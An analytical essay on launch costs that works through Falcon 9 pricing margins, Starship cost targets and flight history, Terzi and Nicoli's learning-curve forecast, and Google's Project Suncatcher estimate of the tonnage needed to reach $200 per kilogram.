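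In the model, Falcon 9 sells for an average of $3,410 per kilogram in 2010 dollars, of which 77% is margin. That leaves a cost of about $780 per kilogram, or $12 million for a 15-tonne launch ($17 million to $18 million in 2026 dollars). This is close to Musk's marginal figure, and the margin is close to the 75% that the Google team took as the highest estimate for SpaceX. The agreement is encouraging, but the model's cost is inferred from bidding behaviour, not measured. When Su and colleagues assumed that experience does not lower costs, their estimates implied a cost of about $1,250 per kilogram and a margin of about two-thirds.

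The reason for such a large margin is easiest to see in a simplified version of the bidding problem. Suppose a seller has nothing left to learn, so that it cares only about the profit on the present sale. (Su and colleagues treat Falcon 9 almost this way, fixing its know-how at the maximum because it flies so often for Starlink and commercial customers.) With their formula for demand, its best price is:

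price = cost + 1 / (α × (1 − s))

Here α measures how strongly a higher price deters the buyer, and s is the seller's chance of winning. The estimated α is 0.63 for each $1,000 per kilogram, and Falcon 9 wins about 8.4 of the 20 chances a year, so s is 0.42. The markup is therefore 1 / (0.63 × 0.58), or about $2,700 per kilogram, close to the $2,630 in the full model.

Cost affects this markup only through s. When its cost falls, the seller lowers its price a little, wins more often, and can then charge a larger markup. The customer therefore receives a fraction 1 − s of each dollar saved, which here is 58 cents. Only about $780 of cost per kilogram remains, so even if Falcon 9 flights cost SpaceX nothing, the price would fall by no more than about $450 per kilogram, or 13%. In this market, further learning cannot bring the price near a few hundred dollars per kilogram.

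Su and colleagues also ran the model without Falcon 9's commercial and Starlink flights, so SpaceX could gain experience only from government launches. In that run, its average price was lower, at $2,460 per kilogram, and it bid below cost in the first year. A company that needs experience will accept a low price to win launches, but Starlink gave SpaceX that experience and so removed this reason to discount.

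### Would new rivals force the price down?

One could object that SpaceX's margin depends on weak competition, and that competition is coming. The best precedent is SpaceX's own entry into the market. In 2006 Boeing and Lockheed Martin merged their launch businesses into United Launch Alliance (ULA), which had no domestic rival for government launches of this size until SpaceX qualified for military missions. In Su and colleagues' price series, the average price rose from about $8,200 per kilogram before the merger to $11,000 after it, even though the two companies had gained experience with their rockets. SpaceX then won its first military contract by undercutting ULA by 40%, and ULA cut its own prices by as much as a third.

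In one run of the model, SpaceX faces a stronger rival because ULA has its new rocket, Vulcan, in 2017, eight years before the government certified it for military launches. Vulcan has the same underlying costs as Falcon 9 in this run, and the government prefers it at equal experience. This competition cuts Falcon 9's average price for 2017 to 2023 almost in half, from $3,410 to $1,740 per kilogram. No plausible amount of additional learning lowers the price that much in the model.

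Real entrants have priced less aggressively so far. Su and colleagues calculate that ULA's 2023 contracts for Vulcan worked out at $3,293 per kilogram, against $3,317 for Falcon 9. Rocket Lab is developing Neutron, a partly reusable rocket designed to carry 13 tonnes. Developments Today gives its price as about $55 million, or about $4,200 per kilogram, the same as a Falcon 9 that lands its booster. Both companies have priced to match SpaceX and have little reason to go lower while customers have few alternatives. Vulcan has also had trouble staying in service. In October 2026 the Space Force moved six national security launches to SpaceX while Vulcan was grounded, according to a headline carried with SatNews' *SpaceX Returns to Profitability With $4.4 Billion Third Quarter* (2026).

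Blue Origin may be a more serious threat. It landed the booster of its New Glenn rocket for the first time in November 2025, and earlier that year the Space Force had divided $13.7 billion in launch contracts among Blue Origin, SpaceX and ULA. Chinese companies are close behind. Two of their reusable rockets, Zhuque-3 and Long March 12A, reached orbit in December 2025, although both lost their boosters on landing. Chinese rockets could lower prices for some customers, but American export rules keep satellites with American parts off them, and governments rarely buy foreign launches. Only 7.5% of the government launches in Su and colleagues' data used another country's rocket.

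SpaceX could also respond to a rival by cutting its price, and its estimated costs are low enough that it could cut deeply and still make a profit. A new company with a half-empty factory could not match those cuts for long. That risk may discourage investors from backing a price war, which would help explain why entrants have priced level with Falcon 9.

Orbital computing might bring prices down even without a new rival to SpaceX. The government buys a limited number of launches and values reliability above price, so α is small and the markup is large. Data-centre operators would buy thousands of tonnes if launch were cheap enough and almost nothing if it were not. If buyers were twice as sensitive to price, the markup in the formula would halve, provided the chance of winning stayed the same. A profit-seeking SpaceX could then have good reason to offer data-centre operators a low price,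 perhaps through a separate contract that leaves the government's price unchanged. The Falcon record cannot show whether it would, because no outside customer has yet wanted launches on that scale.

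## Starship: cost targets and analysts' forecasts since 2019

SpaceX is developing Starship to launch on that scale. The rocket has two stages, the Super Heavy booster and an upper stage also called Starship. SpaceX plans to catch both with mechanical arms on the launch tower so it can fly them again. Musk gave his best-known cost target for the rocket in 2019, more than three years before its first full test flight.

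### Musk's targets

In November 2019, Musk said at a US Air Force event that a Starship flight would use about $900,000 of propellant and might cost about $2 million once operating costs were included. He gave no deadline for reaching that figure and said the money would come "out of SpaceX's pocket". New Space Economy stresses that the figure was a target for the company's own cost, not a price.

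Musk's target of $2 million per flight works out to $20 per kilogram at 100 tonnes per flight, and propellant accounts for $9 of that. The remaining $1.1 million per flight would have to cover ground crews, inspections, repairs, the launch site and a share of the cost of building the rocket. The lowest estimate for a Falcon 9 flight is $15 million, mostly for a new upper stage. The Starship target therefore assumes that both stages come back and need very little work before flying again.

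In February 2022 Musk gave a less ambitious but more specific target, saying he was highly confident that a launch would cost less than $10 million "all in" within two to three years. Reporters took "all in" to mean all of SpaceX's expenses for the flight. With a 100-tonne payload, that is under $100 per kilogram. Musk added that later flights might cost a few million dollars, or perhaps as little as $1 million, but gave no deadline for those figures.

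### Citi's forecast for 2040

Also in 2022, Citi analysts forecast that launch would cost about $100 per kilogram by 2040, with a bull case of about $30 and a bear case of about $300. These figures are probably prices customers would pay, since the analysts were estimating how large the space market could become.

If Citi's forecast of $100 per kilogram is a price, SpaceX's own cost would have to be lower still. A full 100-tonne flight would bring in $10 million, so to keep the 77% margin that Su and colleagues estimated for Falcon 9, SpaceX would have to fly Starship for about $2.3 million, close to Musk's 2019 target. At the same margin, even the bear case would require a cost of about $7 million per flight, below the limit Musk set in 2022. Citi's cases become easier to reach if the payload grows or competition reduces the margin, and there are still 14 years for either to happen.

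### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX was more cautious in the prospectus for its share sale. In the amended version of 3 June 2026, *S-1/A#2*, the company aims to cut the cost of reaching orbit by 99% or more from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram, but gives no date. That would bring the cost to $185 per kilogram or less. At $185, a 100-tonne flight would cost $18.5 million, nearly twice Musk's 2022 limit and nine times his 2019 target. The cost per kilogram would be 94% below Falcon 9's current price of about $3,200 at full payload.

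SpaceX does not specify whether $185 per kilogram is its own cost or the price customers would pay. If it is SpaceX's cost and the margin stays at 77%, customers would pay about $800 per kilogram.

The payload figures are also design goals. SpaceX designed the current version, V3, to carry 100 tonnes with both stages reusable, and expects later versions to carry twice as much, possibly starting with V4. In the prospectus glossary, SpaceX defines payload capacity as a theoretical figure from computer simulations and cautions that actual payload may vary by mission.

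SpaceX's long-term goal is to add 100 gigawatts of orbital computing capacity a year, using satellites that provide more than 100 kilowatts per tonne. That means launching about a million tonnes a year, roughly 450 times what the company launched in 2025. At 100 tonnes per flight, Starship would have to fly 10,000 times a year, or about 27 times a day.

SpaceX calls orbital computing an "incredibly difficult technical challenge" and says only it can solve the problem at scale in the near term. In its summary of risks, it warns that orbital computing "may not achieve commercial viability", and elsewhere it concedes that the timeline for the 100-gigawatt goal may be "difficult or impossible to determine". These warnings are weak evidence of private doubts at the company, because lawyers write such lists to cover almost everything that could go wrong. A more informative warning to investors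 is that any failure or delay in developing Starship at scale, or in reaching the necessary launch rate, would delay or limit SpaceX's orbital computing plans.

The table converts each cost forecast to dollars per kilogram at 100 tonnes and gives its status in early December 2026.

| Forecast | What it measures | Per kilogram | Due | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2019: about $2 million per flight | SpaceX's cost | $20 | No date | Open |
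| Musk, 2022: under $10 million per flight | SpaceX's cost | Under $100 | February 2025 at the latest | Missed |
| Musk, 2022: perhaps $1 million per flight | SpaceX's cost | $10 | No date | Open |
| Citi, 2022: base case (bull and bear cases) | Probably customer price | $100 ($30 and $300) | 2040 | Open |
| SpaceX, 2026: at least 99% below $18,500 per kilogram | Cost or price, unspecified | $185 or less | No date | Open |
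| SpaceX, 2026: first payload delivered to orbit | Date only | – | Second half of 2026 | Met in September |
| SpaceX, 2026: first computing satellites | Date only | – | 2028 at the earliest | Open |

SpaceX met its payload deadline less than four months after filing the prospectus. It was already close to flying the mission when it filed, so this success is weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts made years ahead.

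### Fifteen flights

Starship had flown 15 times by early December 2026, including four that year. Flight 12, in May, was the first to use V3 hardware. Flight 13, on 24 July, stayed below orbital speed, and its booster came down on target but hit the water hard, according to Spaceflight Now's *Super Heavy-Starship rocket chalks up mostly successful test flight* (2026).

Flight 14, on 28 September, was the first to reach orbit. It released 26 of SpaceX's new Starlink V3 satellites, the rocket's first substantial payload in orbit. According to the company's account, reproduced by David (2026) in *SpaceX Report*, one of the upper stage's six engines shut down early during the climb, and the other five burned longer to compensate. As a precaution, controllers shortened the mission and brought the stage down in the Pacific. The booster splashed down in the Gulf of Mexico.

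On Flight 15, launched on 13 November, SpaceX tried for the first time to catch both stages. A fuel-system alarm diverted the booster to the sea. The upper stage released another 26 satellites, circled the Earth 14 times and returned after 22.5 hours to the launch tower, where the mechanical arms caught it. Boyle (2026), in *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*, reports that engineers still had to study how well the upper stage's heat shield had withstood re-entry.

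SpaceX has caught three boosters and reflown two of them, but all three belonged to the first version of the rocket (David, 2026, *Starship Flight 15*). It has not yet caught a V3 booster, reflown an upper stage or recovered both stages from one flight. A recovered stage may also not be ready to fly again soon. NASA needed weeks or months to prepare a recovered Shuttle orbiter for its next flight.

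SpaceX has also not shown that Starship can carry 100 tonnes. The company expects one flight to carry up to 60 V3 satellites, and each of the two orbital flights carried 26. If 60 satellites make up a full 100-tonne load, 26 weigh about 43 tonnes. That is still more than twice the most Falcon 9 has carried while landing its booster. Test flights may carry light loads for safety, so the shortfall doesn't show that the design figure is wrong.

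SpaceX will probably not refly a V3 vehicle before 2027. Flight 16 is due in December, but SpaceX plans to use two new vehicles for it, Lausson (2026) reports in *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship devait marquer un tournant*. The flight was meant to be the first from Florida, but it may instead repeat Flight 15 from Texas, which would push the first Florida launch to February. The US aviation regulator's documents also no longer list a target date of 10 December.

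### One public contract price

SpaceX has not published a standard price for a Starship launch, but Voyager Technologies, which is developing the Starlab commercial space station, disclosed in its annual report that it will pay $90 million for a dedicated launch. Okafor (2026), in *Voyager's 10-K Accidentally Disclosed the Most Important Number in Space Economics*, divides this by a payload of 150 tonnes to get $600 per kilogram. With V3's payload of 100 tonnes, the price is $900 per kilogram, close to the $800 implied by the prospectus target and a Falcon-sized margin.

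Voyager is paying $90 million for a whole flight, though, so its price per kilogram will depend on the mass of its station. A 40-tonne station would cost $2,250 per kilogram to launch. The flight costs about a fifth more than the posted price of a Falcon 9, so only customers who can use Starship's greater capacity save money. The contract is also for a single, unusually large object, and SpaceX might well charge less per flight to a customer buying hundreds of flights.

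The launch is expected in 2029, according to GovConWire. If the price is then $900 per kilogram at full payload, it would have to fall by about 18% a year to reach Citi's $100 in 2040, and by about 10% a year to reach the bear case of $300. Falcon 9's price per kilogram fell by about 8% in total between 2018 and 2026, after inflation.

### Late, or too low?

Starship did not meet Musk's target of $10 million per flight by the February 2025 deadline, though its cost could still fall to that level later. It had not reached orbit by then, and it delivered its first substantial payload 19 months after the deadline. SpaceX does not publish the cost of a flight, but the two orbital flights must have cost far more than $10 million each, because both ended with the loss of a booster that has 33 engines. By comparison, a Falcon 9 flight costs an estimated $15 million, most of which goes on an upper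 stage with one engine.

It will not be clear whether Musk's target of under $10 million per flight is wrong too until SpaceX reflies both stages regularly. One reason for doubt is the cost of keeping the programme running. SpaceX spent $930 million on Starship research and development in the first quarter of 2026 without launching one. At that rate, it would need more than 370 flights a year to bring this spending alone below $10 million per flight. Development spending should fall as the design settles, and Musk may not have meant to include it. But even a standing cost of $1 billion a year, about a quarter of the present rate, would require more than 100 flights a year. NASA's forecast for the Shuttle was wrong because it underestimated the cost of being ready to fly.

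Payload is the other uncertainty. It matters because Musk's targets are per flight, while data-centre operators care about the price per kilogram. A $10 million flight carrying 43 tonnes costs about $230 per kilogram, more than twice the cost per kilogram at full load.

For orbital computing, errors in forecasting how far Starship's price will fall would matter more than errors in forecasting when. If launch becomes cheap enough five years late, operators can build their data centres five years later, but waiting may not help if the price settles at several hundred dollars per kilogram.

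### The booster precedent

Defenders of these forecasts usually argue that SpaceX delivers late but does deliver. A good deal of evidence supports this, since most of the company's engineering steps have eventually succeeded. SpaceX was routinely reusing the boosters of an orbital rocket when no competitor could land one. In 2019 Musk presented Starship as a rocket whose two stages would both return, and seven years later SpaceX caught an upper stage coming back from orbit.

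Booster reuse is the best test of this defence because SpaceX has finished the engineering and customers have had years to see the effect. The company more than delivered on the hardware, but the savings were smaller than forecast. In 2011 Musk suggested that reuse might cut costs by a factor of a hundred. Costs have fallen by a factor of four or five at most, based on the 2011 price, which included some profit, and Su and colleagues' estimate of what a flight costs SpaceX now. Customers have not received even the 30% price cut that Shotwell estimated.

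Musk could fairly defend his 2011 argument by saying that the factor of a hundred was for a rocket that flies repeatedly, like an aeroplane. Falcon 9 still throws away its upper stage, so on this view Starship will be the first proper test of the forecast. But this defence also means that SpaceX's success with boosters is poor evidence for a $2 million flight. It is better evidence that SpaceX will eventually refly the upper stage, which is necessary for the target but does not guarantee it.

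This defence also has a weakness, since a target without a date can always be described as late. Some plans do end, as when dearMoon, a private trip around the Moon planned for Starship, was cancelled. The $10 million target is more useful than the $2 million one because it had a deadline and a stated scope. SpaceX could therefore settle whether the cost level was right by publishing what a flight costs once it has reflown both stages.

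## The worldwide curve: Terzi and Nicoli's study of 4,405 launches

Terzi and Nicoli followed the average cost of reaching orbit across 4,405 launches between 1960 and 2025, whereas any forecast for Starship depends on one rocket. Their data cover more than 330 rocket versions from the United States, Russia, China, Europe, India, Japan and several smaller programmes. In 2024 dollars, Terzi and Nicoli found that the average fell from $87,023 per kilogram to $3,868, and they forecast about $1,600 for 2030 and $300 for 2040. The 2040 forecast is a worldwide average, and it is not far above the $200 in the Google team's estimate.

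### What the average measures

For each rocket, Terzi and Nicoli used the unit flyaway cost, which covers manufacturing, overheads, recurring engineering, tooling and quality control but not development. Excluding development makes sense in a study of learning, because building more rockets doesn't reduce what was already spent on the design, but a launch company still has to recover that money. SpaceX's 2025 spending on Starship development, for example, came to about $1,400 per kilogram the company launched that year.

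The definition suits rockets that fly once. It is less clear how it applies to a Falcon 9 booster that flies 30 times, and for modern rockets the researchers relied on public online cost estimates, some of which may really be prices. SpaceX launches about three-quarters of the world's payload, so the average allows a rough check. If Falcon 9 entered the data at its posted price, about $3,100 per kilogram in 2024 dollars, other rockets would have to average about $6,200. If it entered at the cost that Su and colleagues inferred, about $1,100, the others would have to average about $12,000, which would mean they had improved little since the early 2000s. The first case is easier to believe, and it would mean that the recent part of the curve reflects SpaceX's prices more than its costs.

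The average is also calculated as if every rocket flew full. Terzi and Nicoli divided each rocket's cost by the most it could lift to LEO, converting the capacity of rockets built for higher orbits. By this measure, the rockets launched in 2025 could carry about 4,900 tonnes. Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics*, a catalogue kept by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell, lists 3,194 tonnes of payload for that year, and BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* estimates 2,700 tonnes. Dividing the total launch cost by those masses gives an average of between $5,900 and $7,000 per kilogram in 2025. Part of the gap between capacity and payload comes from satellites that went to higher orbits, where a rocket can carry less.

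The study probably leaves out Soviet launches. Jonathan's Space Pages counts about 6,770 launches that reached orbit by the end of 2025, about 2,400 more than the study includes. *Space Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2024), an earlier version of the study, excluded the Soviet Union because its data were poor. The 2026 version lists Russia and Ukraine among its countries, but not the Soviet Union. If Soviet launches are missing, some of the fall in average cost during the 1990s may reflect cheap Russian rockets entering the data rather than any rocket becoming cheaper.

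### Sixty-five years of average cost

Most of the fall happened in two periods. In the first, the race to the Moon, the average dropped by more than three-quarters as rockets grew from a few tonnes of capacity to the huge Saturn V. After the last Saturn V flew, the average rose slightly and then stayed roughly level until the early 1990s, even though the Shuttle began flying during that time.

| Year | Average cost per kilogram (2024 dollars) | Version of the study |
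|---|---|---|
| 1960 | $87,023 | 2026 |
| Early 1970s | about $20,000 | 2026 |
| Early 2000s | about $15,000 | 2024 |
| 2015 | $9,338 | 2024 |
| 2022 | $6,050 | 2024 |
| 2023 | $3,961 | 2024 |
| 2024 | $3,841 | January 2026 seminar |
| 2025 | $3,868 | 2026 |

Terzi and Nicoli attribute the plateau to the Cold War, when governments launched on their own countries' rockets whatever the cost. Satellite companies, which cared much more about price, became interested in space in the 1980s. As a result, the gap between cheap and expensive launches narrowed, settling at a lower level by about 1995.

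The last three rows matter most for a forecast. The 2024 figure comes from the abstract of a talk on the study, for which Terzi and Nicoli used a smaller dataset, so small differences between the rows mean little. The average has hardly moved since 2023, although rockets launched more capacity in those years than ever before. It fell by about a third between 2022 and 2023, while the total capacity launched to date grew by only 8%.

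### The learning rate depends on which years are counted

A single line fitted to all 65 years accounts for 79% of the variation in average cost on a logarithmic scale. Its slope, b, is about 0.34, which gives the 21.2% learning rate. A line fitted only to the years since 2000 accounts for 95% of the variation.

Time predicts cost almost as well as tonnage does. Terzi and Nicoli also fitted a constant yearly decline, which accounts for 74% of the variation in cost over the whole period and 91% since 2000. Nagy, Lafond and their colleagues found the same pattern for other products, and it leaves the same doubt about whether tonnage causes the decline. Over the whole period, cost fell by 2.9% a year. At that rate, the average would take about a century to fall from $3,868 to $200.

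Terzi and Nicoli also tested whether the good fit was due to chance. They found that cumulative payload follows a steady trend while average cost wanders more like a random walk, and they argue that this combination rules out a spurious result. Their argument is weaker than they suggest, because a random walk plotted against a steady trend often fits well by chance. Their other check is more convincing. They re-estimated the curve with methods that allow each year's error to carry over into the next, and the slope did not change.

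The slope varies greatly by period, however. Terzi and Nicoli estimate that cost fell 17% per doubling during the Cold War and 44% afterwards. They take the difference as early evidence that competition between states improved efficiency less than commerce and international cooperation did later. In a statistical test, the relation changed most sharply in 2010, the year Falcon 9 first flew.

Part of this contrast arises because the total launched to date now takes longer to double. In the early 1960s the total was so small that it could double quickly. By 2015 it was about 21,900 tonnes of capacity, and by the end of 2025 it had reached roughly 40,000 tonnes, still less than double. The 2024 version gives 31,183 tonnes for the end of 2023, and the launches of 2024 and 2025 account for the rest. If launch gets cheaper each year for reasons unrelated to tonnage, such as better engines or bolder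 companies, the cost decline per doubling will look larger when doublings take longer, even if the yearly progress is the same.

Terzi and Nicoli found that launch has a steeper learning curve than solar panels (20.2%) and than Atlantic shipping of cotton and wheat in the steamship era (15.5%). But the price of solar panels fell 99.8% between 1975 and 2023, against 85.3% for launch. Launch costs fell more per doubling of output only because total output grew much less. In University of Cambridge's *Space cargo costs could fall more than 90% by 2040*, Terzi takes the steeper curve as a sign that there is plenty of scope for further reductions. It could equally mean that something other than tonnage brought launch costs down.

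### Switching rockets or learning to build them

Terzi and Nicoli compared each rocket family with its own past to see how much cheaper a rocket gets with practice, controlling for anything that affected all rockets in a given year. This gave them the 6% rate for a single family, or about 8% in the years since the Cold War. The fit was much looser than for the worldwide curve.

These rates may be somewhat too low. Where the researchers had no cost for a rocket, they sometimes used the cost of its closest relative in the same family, which hides any difference between the two. The dataset also seems to record costs by rocket version. If so, it omits any savings from building the same version year after year. Even doubling the rate to 16% would leave it far below the worldwide 44%.

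The rest of the worldwide decline came from customers and governments moving their payloads to cheaper rockets. Terzi and Nicoli separated the two effects with a Bennet decomposition, a standard method for explaining why an average has changed:

change in average cost = Σ (average share × change in cost) + Σ (change in share × average cost)

Both sums run over the rocket families. A family's share is its fraction of all payload, and "average" means the mean of the values at the start and end of the period. The first sum measures the effect of families getting cheaper, and the second measures the effect of payload moving between families.

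Suppose an old rocket costs $10,000 per kilogram and carries 80% of the world's payload, while a new one costs $3,000 and carries 20%. The average cost per kilogram is $8,600. Some years later the old rocket costs $9,500, the new one costs $2,800, and their shares have swapped. The average is now $4,140, a fall of $4,460. Only $350 of that fall comes from the rockets becoming slightly cheaper, and the other $4,110 comes from the shift of payload to the new rocket.

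The real figures follow a similar pattern. Before 1995, switching between families accounted for the whole decline, and costs within families actually rose. Governments tried many designs and abandoned most before anyone had built enough to get good at it. After 1995, switching and falling costs within families both lowered the average, but switching contributed more.

The switch to Falcon 9 can happen only once, which complicates forecasting. If SpaceX already carries three-quarters of the world's payload at about $3,100 per kilogram, moving the remaining quarter onto Falcon 9 would lower the average by only about 20%. That may be why the average stalled after 2023. Any larger decline requires a cheaper rocket, which Terzi and Nicoli expect to be Starship. They estimate that it will cost about $1,000 per kilogram from the start of service, possibly falling below $500 within a few years.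 They estimate an initial cost of about $1,500 per kilogram for Blue Origin's New Glenn.

### The rate behind the forecast

Terzi and Nicoli's forecast for 2030 and 2040 uses a steeper slope instead of the 21.2% rate. They fitted it to the years since 2010 because costs fell faster in that period. The article's main text doesn't give the slope's value, but readers can calculate it from the published numbers.

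In the central scenario, the payload launched each year keeps growing at 13.3%, its average pace from 2010 to 2025, and rises from 4,900 tonnes to about 9,100 in 2030 and 32,000 in 2040. The cumulative total grows from 40,000 tonnes to about 76,000 in 2030 and 270,000 in 2040. The University of Cambridge gives the unrounded cost forecasts for those two years as $1,569 and $273. In Wright's formula, that fall in cost over that much growth implies an exponent b of about 1.4, or a learning rate of about 62% per doubling.

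The 2024 version supports this estimate. It lists a cost forecast beside each cumulative total, and any two rows give b = 1.38, a learning rate of 61.5%, although Terzi and Nicoli highlighted a rate of 32.7% in the text. The 2026 forecasts lie almost exactly on the same line.

The Terzi and Nicoli study also includes a conservative scenario that uses average growth since 1995 and a bullish one that uses growth since 2016. A fourth scenario uses exponential smoothing, a statistical method that projects a series from its most recent movements. In this table, the conservative and bullish costs are calculated using a 62% rate, and the smoothing costs are calculated from the reductions reported in the study.

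| Scenario | Yearly growth in payload | Cumulative capacity in 2040 | Cost in 2030 | Cost in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | Roughly none | 107,000 tonnes | $2,100 | $970 |
| Conservative | 7.5% | 178,000 tonnes | $1,750 | $480 |
| Central | 13.3% | 270,000 tonnes | $1,569 | $273 |
| Bullish | 21% | 504,000 tonnes | $1,350 | $110 |

The smoothing scenario amounts to launching about 4,400 tonnes a year until 2040, slightly less than in 2025, yet the average cost still falls by 75%. Tonnage contributes little to that result, which comes from assuming that each doubling will repeat the cost decline of the decade in which Falcon 9 took over the market.

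That assumption rests on roughly one doubling of cumulative capacity since 2010, and the central forecast extends the slope over nearly three more. It also fits the period since 2023 poorly. At a 62% reduction per doubling, the increase from 31,183 to about 40,000 tonnes should have cut the average by about 29%, but it fell by only about 2%.

The tonnage needed to reach $200 per kilogram depends heavily on the learning rate. Each row of the next table starts from $3,868 per kilogram and 40,000 tonnes. The costs for 2030 and 2040 use the central scenario's tonnages.

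| Learning rate | Where it comes from | Cost in 2030 | Cost in 2040 | Growth in cumulative capacity to reach $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Within rocket families since the Cold War | $3,600 | $3,100 | 49 billion times |
| 21.2% | All launches, 1960 to 2025 | $3,100 | $2,000 | 5,500 times |
| 32.7% | All launches in the 2024 version | $2,700 | $1,300 | 180 times |
| 44% | Launches since the Cold War | $2,300 | $780 | 35 times |
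| 62% | Implied by the forecast | $1,600 | $270 | 8 times |

At a 62% learning rate, the world reaches $200 per kilogram after launching a total of about 330,000 tonnes, and at 44% after about 1.4 million. At the headline rate it needs about 220 million tonnes, which would take almost 7,000 years at the pace forecast for 2040. The tonnage in the 8% row is physically absurd, although strictly that rate applies to the tonnage of a single rocket family.

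The worldwide learning rate is also sensitive to the data used. Between the 2024 and 2026 versions of the study, the researchers extended and revised their data, and the headline rate fell from 32.7% to 21.2%. That raised the growth needed to reach $200 per kilogram from 180-fold to 5,500-fold, so neither figure is a sound basis for planning.

The central forecast for 2040 fell from $1,260 to $273. The slope barely changed, so the drop came from a higher assumed tonnage. In the 2024 version, cumulative capacity reached about 89,000 tonnes by 2040, about a third of the new figure.

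### What the forecast asks of Starship

The forecast is an average across all rockets, so it can also be converted into a market share for Starship. If Starship costs $1,000 per kilogram in 2030 and all other launches still cost the 2025 average, Starship would have to provide about 80% of the world's launch capacity for the average to reach $1,569. SpaceX already holds roughly that share with Falcon 9, so this is possible, but the company would have to move nearly all its traffic to Starship within about four years.

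The 2040 forecast is harder to meet. Even if every kilogram in the world flew on Starship at $500, the average would be nearly twice the forecast $273. Meeting it would require Starship to become much cheaper than the researchers' own estimate for its early years, or another rocket to undercut Starship. Learning within rocket families was measured at 6% to 8%, and even at 8% Starship would need about 150 times its early tonnage to get from $500 to $273. The saving would therefore have to come from redesign or from flying each vehicle many more times.

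### The hindcast from 2015

Terzi and Nicoli tested their method with a hindcast of the ten years after 2015. The conservative scenario, based on a 30-year trend in payload, did best, and its forecasts stayed within the margin of error until 2023. Exponential smoothing did worst. Costs generally fell further than the method predicted. Terzi and Nicoli conclude that their forecasts for 2030 and 2040 are "at best" conservative estimates, and note that payload has grown 31% a year since 2020, compared with 4% a year from 2000 to 2019.

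In their 2024 version, Terzi and Nicoli forecast an average of $4,161 to $4,365 for 2025. The figure in the 2026 data is 7% to 11% lower. This small test supports their view, although the 2023 average was already below the forecast range when they made the forecast.

The hindcast supports the 2026 forecast less than it appears to. A curve fitted only to data available in 2015 could not include the effects of reusing boosters or of Starlink filling hundreds of launches. The 2026 forecast uses a much steeper slope that already includes those effects, so the old curve's error is little evidence of whether the new one will be too high or too low. If the fall in costs after 2015 was a one-off, the steeper slope has made the forecast too optimistic.

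It is also a single successful test over one decade. Farmer and Lafond used thousands of hindcasts to estimate the typical errors of their forecasts. Nobody can do that for launch, which has only one worldwide history. If the same test had started in 1975, the curve from the 1960s would have predicted a steady decline in cost just as the long plateau began.

Recent tonnage gives no clear signal either, because the 31% annual growth comes largely from one customer, Starlink, and SpaceX's tonnage dipped in the first half of 2026. Starship could reverse that dip quickly.

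### What could slow the decline

Terzi and Nicoli list several reasons why their forecast might fail. Orbital debris could force countries to launch less. Forecasting is also difficult when an industry is changing quickly, because models are based on past data that may no longer apply. Terzi told Choi (2026), for *Rocket launch costs have dropped 96% since 1960*, that such forecasting was "very hard in general, and therefore also in our case". Costs could turn out higher or lower than forecast, but the article mostly discusses this uncertainty as a reason to expect them to fall faster.

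Their concern about geopolitics follows from the decomposition. If most of the saving comes from moving payload to the cheapest rocket, governments that insist on using their own rockets will forgo it. If a quarter of the world's capacity still flies on national rockets at $3,000 per kilogram in 2040, the average will be at least $750 per kilogram, however cheap Starship becomes.

Such a split would worsen the average more than it would harm orbital data centres, because an operator needs only one affordable rocket. Terzi and Nicoli made this point about solar power stations in orbit, which become feasible once a single provider reaches the break-even cost. The average can therefore hide a cheap rocket that is already flying. If only one such rocket were available, though, an operator would face the monopoly pricing that Terzi and Nicoli warn about.

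## Google's Project Suncatcher: 370,000 tonnes to reach $200 per kilogram

Google's forecast uses the same formula as Terzi and Nicoli's, but draws only on SpaceX's prices. The Google team chose a price, $200 per kilogram, and calculated the tonnage SpaceX would have to launch to reach it, whereas Terzi and Nicoli assumed a tonnage and calculated the cost.

### What Google proposed

Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025 as a "moonshot", its word for a long-shot research project (Beals, *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*, 2025). Its satellites would carry TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs for its data centres, and exchange data by laser. Links fast enough for large AI jobs need much more light at the receiver than ordinary satellite laser links do, so the satellites would have to fly very close together. The team's example cluster has 81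 satellites at an altitude of about 650 km, all within a kilometre of the cluster's centre and some only 100 to 200 metres apart. Google and the satellite company Planet plan to launch two prototypes by early 2027.

Most of the paper is about engineering, including laser links, formation flying and a test of whether a TPU can survive the radiation. In the launch analysis, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ask whether high launch costs, which had defeated earlier plans to collect solar power in space on a large scale, would also rule out computing there. They present the result as evidence of a feasible path, not a full economic analysis. They chose $200 per kilogram partly because SpaceX and others often name it as the price below which launch might stop being the limiting cost of ambitious projects. It is also roughly the price at which launch alone would cost as much as a data centre's electricity.

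*The $200/kg Threshold* (2026), an independent analysis of orbital data centres, points out that people sometimes repeat the $200 per kilogram figure as though it proved that computing in space would beat computing on Earth, which Google does not claim.

### Fitting the curve

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues plotted SpaceX's lowest inflation-adjusted price per kilogram to date against the total mass it had launched. Falcon 1, a small rocket that flew from 2006 to 2009, cost at least $30,000 per kilogram. Falcon 9 was far cheaper, and Falcon Heavy lowered the price to about $1,800 by the time SpaceX had launched about 400 tonnes. The line through these prices falls by about 20% each time the total mass launched doubles.

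The paper does not show how the team arrived at $1,800, but the figure probably comes from SpaceX's posted 2018 price for Falcon Heavy. That price was $90 million, which is $1,410 per kilogram at the maximum payload of 63.8 tonnes, or about $1,800 after inflation. If that is the source, the figure has the same mismatch of price and payload as the later $1,520.

The curve also covers less experience than it appears to, because most of its length comes from a handful of early flights with light payloads. At a 20% learning rate, a fall from $30,000 to $1,800 per kilogram requires cumulative mass to grow about 6,200 times. If the curve ends at 400 tonnes, it must start at about 64 kg, the mass of one small satellite. That is more than twelve doublings, but the first ten were complete by the time SpaceX had launched 65 tonnes. The $30,000 starting price is also weak evidence, since the team's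 source for it is a news article published in 2002, six years before Falcon 1 first reached orbit.

The slope depends heavily on Falcon Heavy. If the last point were instead Falcon 9's 2018 price at full payload, about $3,500 per kilogram, a line from the same starting point would fall by only about 16% per doubling. The Google team attributes Falcon Heavy's lower price to its larger size.

### From 400 tonnes to 370,000

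With a 20% learning rate, 1/b is 3.106. Putting Google's starting point and target into the formula for the threshold mass gives:

M∗ = 400 × (1,800 / 200)^3.106 = 400 × 921 ≈ 368,000 tonnes

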